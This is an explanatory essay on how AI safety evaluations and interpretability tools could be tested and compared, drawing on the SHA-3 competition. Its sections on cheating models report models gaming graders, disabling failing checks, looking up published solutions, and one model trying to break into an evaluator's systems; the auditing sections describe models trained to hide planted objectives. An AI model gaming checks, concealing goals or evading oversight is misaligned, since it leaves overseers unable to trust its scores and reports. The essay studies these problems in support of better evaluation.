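A developer usually gains from a reassuring result, because it wants customers and regulators to accept its models. An organisation that warns about AI may gain from an alarming result. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and many of its donors presumably give because they think advanced AI could be very dangerous. This possible incentive is a reason to check METR's work, but not evidence that it exaggerates. METR agreed that the risks from Anthropic's July models were low, which is some evidence that it doesn't.

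Government institutes don't sell tests, but they have to justify their budgets and keep developers willing to cooperate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted that the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan had no regulatory powers, and reported critics' concern that their close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality. People also move between the institutes and industry. The UK AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring them gives the institute expertise it would struggle to find elsewhere.

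Developers also fund outside research through shared funds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from leading developers and philanthropies, which pays for independent evaluations, among other things. The Alignment Project, which the UK institute supports, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, according to Granted AI. A shared fund makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but it protects them less if all the companies would dislike the same result.

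### How these stakes differ from those in SHA-3

The SHA-3 entrants had interests too, such as prestige and, for Keccak's designers, the business of the chip makers they worked for. But the function NIST chose was not a test of its designers or their employers. STMicroelectronics, one of those employers, could not use Keccak to make its chips look safer than a rival's, and any flaw in the function would expose the company along with everyone else.

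If a model developer's evaluation tool won a competition like SHA-3's, the developer would gain prestige from the selection and could then gain from every favourable score the tool gave its models. A flaw that helped those models would benefit the developer more as more people used the tool. The closest parallel in cryptography is the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, where the agency that supplied the constants could have exploited a weakness for as long as people used the generator.

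Like the designers who competed in SHA-3, AI developers would want to expose a rival's tool that favoured one company, but they would have less reason to expose a tool that was too easy on all of them. If one model behaves dangerously in 10% of tests and another in 20%, a tool that misses 40% of each model's failures will report 6% and 12%. The ranking is correct and neither company is treated unfairly, but both models look much safer than they are. Evaluators that don't train models would have more reason to complain, provided they didn't depend on the developers for money or access.

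### The case for tools built by developers

Excluding developers would remove this conflict but would also exclude many of the people who know how the models work. Anthropic says Petri's third version can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software used in a real product, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a test. A developer already has those instructions and that software for its own products, and can try a new test on a model months before its public release.

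The January update shows how that expertise can improve a tool. Anthropic's researchers rewrote unrealistic situations and added a filter that made the auditor revise implausible messages before sending them. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs that the model had noticed the test by a median of 47.3%, though Anthropic could only measure cases in which a model mentioned the test in its reasoning. As a side effect, some models missed the temptations because the more realistic versions hid them too well. The work made the test harder for Anthropic's own models to recognize, which a company that wanted only a flattering score would have had little reason to do.

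Developers can also work quickly. Anthropic says that Petri lets a researcher test an idea about a model's behaviour with minutes of hands-on work, instead of building each situation and reading the transcripts by hand. The UK AI Security Institute used a pre-release version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stein and colleagues say that the most independent auditors may be slower and less flexible than private ones. They suggest leaving the most safety-critical model tests to public bodies and more routine ones to private evaluators under public oversight.

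Petri's code is also open, so a sceptic doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's description of how it works. Anyone can read the instructions to the judge, replace the judge with another company's model, add new situations and rerun the test. This is an advantage over a private test, but parts of an open evaluation can still be closed. The judge is often a commercial model whose inner workings are secret, and reading its instructions won't reveal whether it scores answers more generously when they resemble its own. Any developer can also train on the test situations if they are public.

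Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs in an attempt to give up a developer's control of the tool while keeping the benefit of its expertise. The company said this would help the industry see the results as neutral. Petri's neutrality will depend largely on who pays Meridian Labs and who writes the new test situations. Neutral maintainers can also be short of money. Arcadia Impact, which maintains what it calls the largest central collection of open-source AI evaluations, had to appeal for $50,000 to keep operating while it looked for longer-term funding.

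## Can an AI evaluation be attacked in public as a hash function can?

Anyone can look for faults in the code of an open evaluation tool such as Petri. Cryptanalysts attacking a hash function also have an exact claim from its designers to test, such as collision resistance, and the function doesn't change while they attack it. If they find a collision, anyone can confirm it. Evaluations rarely offer any of these advantages, although tool builders and competition organisers could provide some of them.

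### Rates instead of exact claims

One collision refutes the claim that a hash function is collision resistant, but the result of an AI evaluation is usually a rate. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot refuses 95% of dangerous requests. An outsider who finds one request that the chatbot answers has learned something useful but hasn't contradicted the developer. To do that, the outsider would have to try many similar requests and find a clearly lower refusal rate. Even then, the developer could object that the requests were different from its own.

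A rate also has a sampling error. Suppose a model passes half of 400 test questions. If these are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. The model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 55%.

Suppose a second model scores 53%. If the two models answered separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is about 3.5 points, and two equally good models would score at least three points apart about 40% of the time. Each model would have to answer about 2,200 questions before a three-point gap equaled two standard errors.

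Giving both models the same questions helps, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the gap. Suppose the second model passes 36 questions that the first fails, and fails 24 that the first passes. It is still 12 questions ahead, or three points, but the standard error is now √60 / 400, about 1.9 points. Two equally good models that disagreed on 60 questions would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

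Tool builders can make a more exact claim if they don't mention safety. They can say that a specific version of their software, with stated settings, gives a particular model a score within a stated range on particular questions. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can test that claim, as long as nothing has changed.

### Scores that depend on the settings

SHA3-256 gives the same digest for a given input on every computer, but an evaluation's score depends on how the instructions are worded, how long a reply may be, and how the software extracts the answer from the reply. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests with ten models and identified 15 recurring faults, most of them in choices like these.

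The software for one test, RedSage-Bench, cut off every reply at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and it reached a line break while still reasoning, so the software recorded empty replies. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. When the researchers applied one standard set-up to all eight tests, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one test.

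Tests related to safety have the same problem. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small model through three widely used evaluation packages, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, with nominally the same settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on a test of truthfulness and 22.7 points on a test of social bias. The packages measured slightly different things. For example, one compared the probabilities the model assigned to each complete answer, while Inspect compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.

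Li and colleagues also tested whether three models refuse harmless requests, using 48 combinations of settings. All six possible rankings of the models appeared under some combination, and five still appeared when the researchers kept only the more standard settings. An evaluator who favoured one model could therefore have chosen settings that ranked it first, and defended each of them as normal practice.

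Those models were small and compressed to run on ordinary computers, so the results may not carry over to leading models. But larger models' scores can also vary a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, with one set of surrounding software and 55.4% with another. Researchers often present gains of two to four points as real progress.

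A larger test set doesn't solve this. With 40,000 questions instead of 400, the standard error in the earlier example would fall from 2.5 points to 0.25, but a 20-point difference between two packages would remain.

The questions can change too. Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, reached version 4.0 after its maintainers adjusted the time and computing power for each task, repaired faulty tasks and removed those that had become too easy. The changes make it a better test, but scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, and a fault found in the old version may no longer exist.

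NIST handled a similar problem in the SHA-3 competition by freezing every design during a round and allowing changes between rounds. An organiser could do the same with evaluation tools, but it would have to freeze the code, the instructions, the settings and the exact version of any AI model that acts as judge. It would also have to fix what the tested model is allowed to do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, had been running a programming test called SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its staff noticed this only when they read transcripts the others had posted.

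### What counts as a break

A critic of a frozen evaluation still needs evidence, and how convincing it is depends on the kind of fault. Software faults, such as the one that cut off Qwen3.6's replies, are the easiest to demonstrate. They are about as easy to check as a hash collision, because the critic can publish the question, the settings and the model's full reply, and anyone who can run the model can see that the tool recorded nothing.

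Scoring can be wrong even when the software works as intended, sometimes because the answer key contains errors. Berriche and colleagues looked for questions on which most models disagreed with the key, used an automated tool to check 998 of them against online sources, and confirmed 238 errors. That is 24% of the questions checked, but the share across all the questions is probably much lower because the checked ones were selected as suspicious.

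Even a few errors in a benchmark can hide a large difference between good models. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, but that Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a version researchers had corrected.

A more serious scoring fault lets a model get marks without doing the work. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system for finding such faults. It directs an AI coding agent to study a test, look for weaknesses and write a program that exploits them. BenchJack's programs got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular tests for AI agents without solving a single task. It reported 219 distinct flaws in total. In several tests, the model's work shared an environment with the scoring software,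 so the model could interfere with its own marking.

These programs are the closest thing in AI evaluation to a published hash collision. Even people who disagree about what a test should measure would agree that it is flawed if a program can get nearly full marks without attempting any of its tasks. Anyone with the test's code can run such a program and check the score. The score shows that a model could cheat, but not whether any high-scoring model did.

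The researchers also had an AI agent repair the tests and then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones, and its success rate fell by more than half on only four tests. After three rounds of repairs, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four were still open to attack, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks in two of them. Some of the other tests would need a new design that separates the model from the scoring software. As with a hash function, a test that withstands one attacker, such as BenchJack, may still be vulnerable to others.

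The hardest fault to demonstrate is that a test measures the wrong thing. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from whether the software runs reliably, because a flawless program can carry out a badly chosen test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test of whether a model can discover new security flaws. The model receives a program with a flaw and has to exploit the flaw to obtain hidden information. Instead of discovering the flaw, the model may remember it from its training data or find a description online. Evaluators could cut off its internet access, but that would make the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet.

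No single input exposes a fault like this. A critic has to argue about what the test is for, or show that its scores fail to predict how models behave elsewhere. Researchers can partly get around this by planting a known flaw in a model and checking whether a tool finds it. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so even a realistic test can misrepresent its ordinary behaviour.

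An audit by Berriche and colleagues suggests that some cybersecurity tests do not measure what their names imply. In four of the eight tests, more than 95% of the questions were mainly about recalling facts, so a high score on one of these is weak evidence of whether a model could carry out or stop an attack. The eight tests contained 23 separate tasks, but a single underlying factor accounted for about 95% of the variation in the models' scores. The tasks therefore gave much less separate information than their number suggests.

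### Models that cheat

BenchJack was meant to find ways to cheat, but models also do so when nobody has asked them to. In December 2025 NIST published an account by CAISI staff of models cheating in CAISI's own past evaluations. The staff counted a model as cheating if it solved a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluators wanted to measure and what they had built, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

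CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which a model finds the solution somewhere the evaluators didn't intend, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. Solution contamination happens during the test, so it can affect questions written after the model's training ended.

| Test | Intended task | What some models did | Runs solved by cheating |
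|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into a system and find a hidden string | Looked up published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in public software | Read a later version in which people had fixed it | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in public software | Disabled the check that was failing | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through a specified flaw | Overwhelmed the server with traffic | 4.8% |

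These rates are low, but they are averages over several models. All five of the SWE-bench Verified solutions in the third row came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks. Cheating added about one percentage point to its score, a third of the three-point gap in the earlier example, and nothing to the scores of the other four models.

CAISI found these cases with a tool that uses AI models to read transcripts of past tests, as CAISI explains in its worked examples. Staff started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, then checked the results by hand and refined the instructions. The reviewers became more reliable when staff gave them each task's intended solution, because they could then look for successes achieved another way. People confirmed every successful case CAISI reported, but the tool may have missed others.

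Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess the hidden string, but none succeeded. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this kind of review.

In July 2026 the UK institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it in cybersecurity tests. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. On one task that staff had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

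Evaluators can also make tasks impossible on purpose. CAISI's *Background* describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. If a task really is impossible, any model that passes must have cheated, so a critic can prove cheating from the score alone. The method measures a model's willingness to cheat, but it doesn't show which of the model's passes on the ordinary version were honest.

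Evaluators also have to decide how to count the cheating they find. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate how long a software task it could complete half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

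| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is a sensible rule, but it may understate what a model could have done without cheating. An outsider who wanted to challenge the 11-hour figure would need the transcripts to check whether METR had labelled each attempt correctly, but publishing them would reveal the tasks.

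### Why test questions need secrecy

Keccak's designers made it safer to use by publishing everything about it, because more people could then attack it and the function itself stayed the same. Publishing test questions, however, risks contaminating developers' training data. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment that tested models on new problems closely resembling those in GSM8K. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems, which suggests that they had overfit to the original ones.

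Models can also look up the answers to a published test while taking it. Scale AI caught models doing this. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many test sets, the models' performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI.

Keeping a test secret protects its scores, but it also prevents outsiders from correcting the answer key or noticing that the questions suit one company's models. Private tests also leave room for undisclosed arrangements, like the one that gave OpenAI access to many of the FrontierMath problems.

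As one compromise, CAISI suggests sharing the transcripts for a representative part of the test and holding back the rest. Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions and publishes 100, chosen at random, with the models' answers. If critics find faults in ten of those questions, they can estimate that about 10% of the hidden 400 are faulty too, give or take about three points. But they can't tell which hidden questions are faulty, and the evaluator has to replace the 100 it published.

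The software can be public even if the questions must stay secret. A tool such as Inspect reads its questions from a separate file, so publishing the code reveals nothing about them. Outsiders can attack the code for years using practice questions, while the organiser replaces the real questions as often as necessary.

### AITE and the LLM Olympiad

NIST now runs a programme with public rules and hidden questions, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it announced on 27 July (NIST 2026). Organisations supply unpublished data and a task to perform on it, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models in a closed environment. The first three tests use images from quantum devices, genetics and public safety events. They measure ability and don't assess whether the model itself is safe.

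NIST publishes the task and the scoring rule for each test. In the quantum test, for example, the model looks at part of a diagram and gives the probability that it shows a double dot, a single dot or no dot. NIST's *AITE Test Results* defines the score as the mean squared error against an expert's label. If the expert chose a single dot and the model answered 20%, 70% and 10%, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of about 0.047. A critic doesn't need to see any of the 641 test items to object that this formula penalizes the wrong mistakes.

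NIST also posts every submitted system's results with the submitting organisation's name, according to its *AITE Overview*. A developer can't test 27 versions there and reveal only the best, as Meta could on LMArena. But it could still try many versions privately on similar data and submit one.

The programme is very new. In its July road map, NIST (2026) reported three tests and results from one model, and said it eventually hoped to have hundreds of tests. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on so few tasks may not carry over to others. AITE also accepts data whose owners don't want it made public, so outsiders may never be able to check the questions in some tests and will have to rely on NIST.

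Cruz and Aji proposed in March 2026 that organisers should seal the questions only until the test is over. They modelled their "LLM Olympiad" on school competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers would invite anyone to submit difficult tasks, choose some and lock the set. Developers would then submit their models in a fixed form, knowing the rules but not the tasks or even their types. The organisers would run every model with the same software, publish the scores, and then release the tasks and the scoring code. People who write tasks shouldn't enter models in the same round.

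This would give critics nearly everything they need, but only after the results are out. Someone who finds a wrong answer key in the released tasks can show how it changed the ranking, but by then a company may already have used that ranking to justify releasing a model. The organisers also have to write new questions for each round. The software and the rules would carry over, so unlike the questions, they could build up a record of surviving attacks.

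Nobody has yet run the Olympiad as proposed, and Cruz and Aji acknowledge several weaknesses. A small set of tasks could favour some models by chance. The software used to run the contest could also contain errors. If it does, the organisers should announce the fix and rerun every model.

Models that developers won't hand over are a bigger difficulty. The organisers would have to send the questions over the internet to the developer's computers and trust that the same model answered throughout. The developer could also keep the questions. Cruz and Aji would report such results separately, as weaker evidence than results from models that the organisers run. That would put most leading commercial models in the weaker group, unless their developers agreed to run them somewhere the organisers control.

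### Committing to a hidden test set

If the questions stay hidden until after the test, outsiders may suspect that the organiser changed them once it saw how the models did. A hash function can rule this out. Cruz and Aji propose publishing the digest of an encrypted archive of the tasks. A simple version without encryption works like this:

1. The organiser puts the final questions, answers and scoring rules in one file, and generates a random string of 256 bits.
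2. It joins the string to the front of the file, computes the SHA3-256 digest of the result, and publishes the digest before any model takes the test.
3. After the test, it publishes the string and the file.
4. Anyone can join them again, compute the digest and compare it with the published one.

To change the test unnoticed, the organiser would have to prepare two versions with the same digest in advance, like the matching buy and sell orders that Schneier described. Finding such a pair would take about 2^128 operations. The scheme depends on collision resistance because the organiser can choose both versions.

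The random string stops people from using the digest to check guesses about the test. Suppose the organiser picks ten questions from a known list of 20 and keeps them in list order. A computer could quickly hash all 184,756 possible selections to find the match. With the string in front, a guesser would also have to try 2^256 strings for each selection. The string should have a fixed length, so that nobody can later argue about where it ends and the test begins.

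A matching digest proves that the file existed in its final form when the organiser published the digest. It doesn't show that the questions are good, that the answer key is right, or that the questions stayed secret. An organiser could send them to a favoured developer before the test, and the digest would still match.

The organiser could also publish the digests of ten tests and later reveal only the test on which its favourite did best. To prevent this, the rules should allow one digest per round and count the round as failed if the organiser doesn't reveal the matching test. Even then, the digest doesn't prove that the organiser used that file to score the models. Outsiders can check this by rerunning any model they can download, but for other models they need the transcripts or someone they trust who watched the test.

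Developers can make the same kind of commitment by publishing the digest of a model's parameters before the test. This works well if the organiser receives the parameter file to hash. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, outsiders cannot tell whether the model that answers is the one it committed to.

### Publishing only the hashed answers

A public answer key to a test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon would be a useful guide for an attacker. For such tests, Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing the questions with only hashes of the correct answers. A developer hashes its model's answer to a question and checks whether it matches the published hash. The developer learns whether the model was right, but sees the correct answer only if the model has already produced it.

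The organiser doesn't need to see the answers either. Each expert writes some questions and sends them to the organiser with digests of the answers. The organiser passes the questions to the other experts, who send back digests of their own answers. It then keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and for which the digests match. This is a rough check on the answer key, since it misses mistakes that the experts share.

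The method's weakness is that attackers can guess answers. If the answer to a question is yes or no, anyone can hash both words and see which digest matches. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per attempt on one processor core of an ordinary computer. The method also mixes the text of each question into the hash, so an attacker has to start again for every question.

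This makes long searches take much more computing time, but short ones are still quick. Testing both "yes" and "no" takes two minutes. If the answer is one of 1,000 common chemicals, trying them all takes at most about 17 hours on a single core, or ten minutes on 100 cores. An attacker can also ask an AI model for its most likely answers and try those first. If the correct answer is among the model's top 100 guesses, a single core will find it in under two hours, even if the model's first guess is usually wrong.

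The questions therefore need answers that are hard to guess and that everyone writes in exactly the same way. "Sodium chloride" and "table salt" have unrelated digests, so a model that gives the second when the experts gave the first gets no marks. Bricman suggests asking for something like a chemical's standard name. That suits a test of specialised knowledge, but it wouldn't work for most tests of behaviour, because a chatbot can word a refusal of a dangerous request in countless ways and an organiser can't hash them all in advance.

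## Can interpretability tools be compared when the right answer is unknown?

Bricman's method of publishing hashed answers needs experts who know the right answer, but with interpretability tools, usually nobody does. For example, a tool might report that a chatbot refused a dangerous request because it recognised that it was being tested. The refusal doesn't show whether the report is correct, and the chatbot's own explanation may be wrong or dishonest. Researchers can inspect every number the chatbot calculated, but they need the tool to work out what those numbers mean.

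### What the tools produce

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before predicting the next word. The main kinds of interpretability tool examine a model in different ways.

| Family | How it works | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and train a simple classifier to separate them | A score for one property chosen in advance |
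| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A second network learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary | The entries, called features, that are active at each word, often with a short description of each |
| Circuit tracing | Software estimates how much each part of the model, or each connection between parts, affects an answer | A map of the parts that matter, called a circuit |
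| Auditing agent | An AI model questions the tested model and may use other tools on it | A written list of suspected behaviours |

Newer tools don't always fit these families. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is accurate, the description must have carried information about the original. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true as a human reader would understand them.

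An organiser can't compare a probe's score directly with a circuit. To rank tools from different families, the organiser needs a question that all of them can help to answer, and a way of knowing the answer.

### Building in the answer

Researchers can create artificial data with known features and check whether a tool recovers them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this for SAEs, using a standard data set with 16,384 known features. The data are built from the kind of features that SAEs look for, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. One design rebuilt the data more accurately without learning the true features, so a low rebuilding error can be misleading. In another artificial test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features.

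A good result on artificial data proves less than a bad one, because real models may not represent concepts in this way at all.

### Testing a predicted effect

Researchers can test a tool on a real model by changing the activations the tool has identified and checking whether the model's answer changes as predicted. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, described in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), relies on such interventions. It has four tasks and scores submissions on a private test set.

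Suppose a tool has located the activations where a model stores the carried 1 when it adds 17 and 25. The test works like this:

1. The model adds 30 and 47, which involves no carrying, and the software saves the activations that the tool identified.
2. The model starts to add 17 and 25, and the software replaces the same activations with the saved ones.
3. If the tool is right, the model loses the carried 1 and answers 32 instead of 42.

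The score is the share of such pairs in which the model gives the predicted answer. In the model Llama-3.1, a method trained specifically to find the carried digit scored 54% on average across layers and 65% in the best layer.

SAE features did no better than neurons, which are the individual numbers in the model's own activations. On a set of school science questions, for instance, interventions on the part of Llama-3.1 that stores the answer worked 85% of the time with neurons and 74% with SAE features. This was a poor result for SAEs, because they are meant to find more meaningful units than neurons.

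The benchmark's other track tests circuits. The software replaces all activations outside the proposed circuit with those from a different input, then measures how much higher the model still scores the right answer than the wrong one. Suppose this difference is 6 for the whole model, −2 when the software replaces every activation, and 4 when it keeps the circuit. The circuit has recovered (4 + 2) / (6 + 2), or 75%, of the model's behaviour. A tool could recover nearly everything by putting most of the model in its circuit, so the benchmark repeats the test at ten circuit sizes and combines the shortfalls from 100% into one score, where 0 is perfect.

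Random circuits scored about 0.7, while the method that did best overall scored between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the task and model. These large differences support Mueller and colleagues' view that the field has made real progress.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a circuit they had chosen, so they could check methods against the true answer. One method, which measures each connection's effect directly, scored best on a task in GPT-2. On the model with the known circuit, it ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They suggest they may have run this slow method on too few examples. Still, a competition organiser who had only the GPT-2 result would have rated the method highly.

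### When the measurements are too noisy

Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, scored over 200 of them on eight metrics and found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably improve practical performance. The Matryoshka design was slightly worse at rebuilding activations but much better at keeping concepts separate. One test of this separation checks whether changing a few features can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

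David Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin first scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The scores hardly changed on the most stable measures. On one version of targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. At some settings, this measure and one other gave an SAE lower scores the longer it had trained. Chanin concluded that nobody should use either measure.

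He then compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each from three different seeds. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those were the older measures of rebuilding accuracy. On several of the others, each seed produced a different winner, so a contest that trained each variant only once would have chosen a winner largely by luck.

The four variants were deliberately similar. When Chanin compared SAEs with larger differences, the measures gave broadly the same rankings. SAEBench can therefore help researchers reject a poor design, but it often can't show them which of several good ones is best. NIST had a milder version of this problem with the SHA-3 finalists, and chose between them by considering speed, hardware and how much each design differed from SHA-2.

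### Comparing tools with simple methods

Researchers can also judge a tool by how well it does a practical task, because they can check the result without deciding whether the tool has described the model correctly. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

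The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. Detectors that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

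The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing similar disappointments elsewhere. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual data sets but gave no consistent advantage. SAEs did help the DeepMind team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples, though the team thought it could have found these without SAEs, given more time.

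Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even an SAE that described a model perfectly might not produce a better detector, because a probe already does well when researchers have labelled examples of what they want to find. He thought interpretability would be more valuable where such examples are hard to collect. For example, if a model and its user usually agree, it might be difficult to tell whether the model is reporting its own beliefs or the user's.

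This objection is convincing about the choice of task, so an organiser could decide the outcome by choosing tasks that suit one family of tools. But a tool that does no better than a simpler method on the chosen task shouldn't win there, however good its explanations look.

### Planted behaviours

Researchers can make the practical task more like a real safety investigation by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal that objective. Four human teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, had been a good alternative to SAEs in the game. The teams' success was therefore weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appeared.

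People can't play the same game again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human players with an AI agent that starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess.

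The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating. It also received one extra tool, except in the set-up that tested chat alone. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another AI model judged any of them right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of the 13 set-ups.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
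|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that forces the model to begin replies with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. SAEs helped little overall, although they sometimes gave a useful clue. On one version of a model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAEs, and 15 with the tool that forced the model's opening words.

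A success rate depends on the agent as well as the tool. When agents read the Petri summaries, they questioned the model about a third as often as they did without the summaries, and missed behaviours they would normally have found. In one case the summaries described the planted behaviour, growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A more capable agent might use the same tools better and change their ranking, so an organiser would have to use the same agent throughout a round or test each tool with several agents.

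The small number of behaviours also limits precision. Each tool's rate comes from 896 runs, but going from never finding one behaviour to always finding it would raise a tool's rate by seven percentage points, which is more than the gap between Petri and chat alone.

### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. The success rates therefore don't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a problem in a sound model. This is a serious gap, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a tool seems accurate.

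Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw, and a tool flags 90% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. It would correctly flag 45 models and wrongly flag 95, so only about a third of its alarms would be right. It would also miss five flawed models.

The result would look much better in a contest with 500 flawed models and 500 sound ones. The same tool would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would be right. An organiser should therefore publish the two error rates separately, so that users can work out how likely an alarm is to be right where flaws are rarer. Reducing false alarms often matters most. If the tool flagged only 1% of the sound models in the first example, about 83% of its alarms would be right.

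To be 95% confident that a tool's false-alarm rate was below 1%, an organiser would have to test it on about 300 sound models without a single false alarm. The sound models would also need extra training like the flawed models had, but on harmless material. Otherwise a tool could score well by detecting recent retraining rather than the flaw.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research showing that narrow retraining changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training could be more spread out.

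Their results show how much the planting method matters. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also discouraged confessions in two ways, one of which explicitly penalised them. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest combination, which used documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which used conversations and penalties. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

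The overall winner, the tool that gets the model to continue plain text, gained most of its advantage on models whose flaws were planted by training on documents. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may write another one, but a model whose flaw arose naturally would have no such documents to repeat. A contest that planted all its flaws through documents could therefore select a tool that was nearly useless against other flaws.

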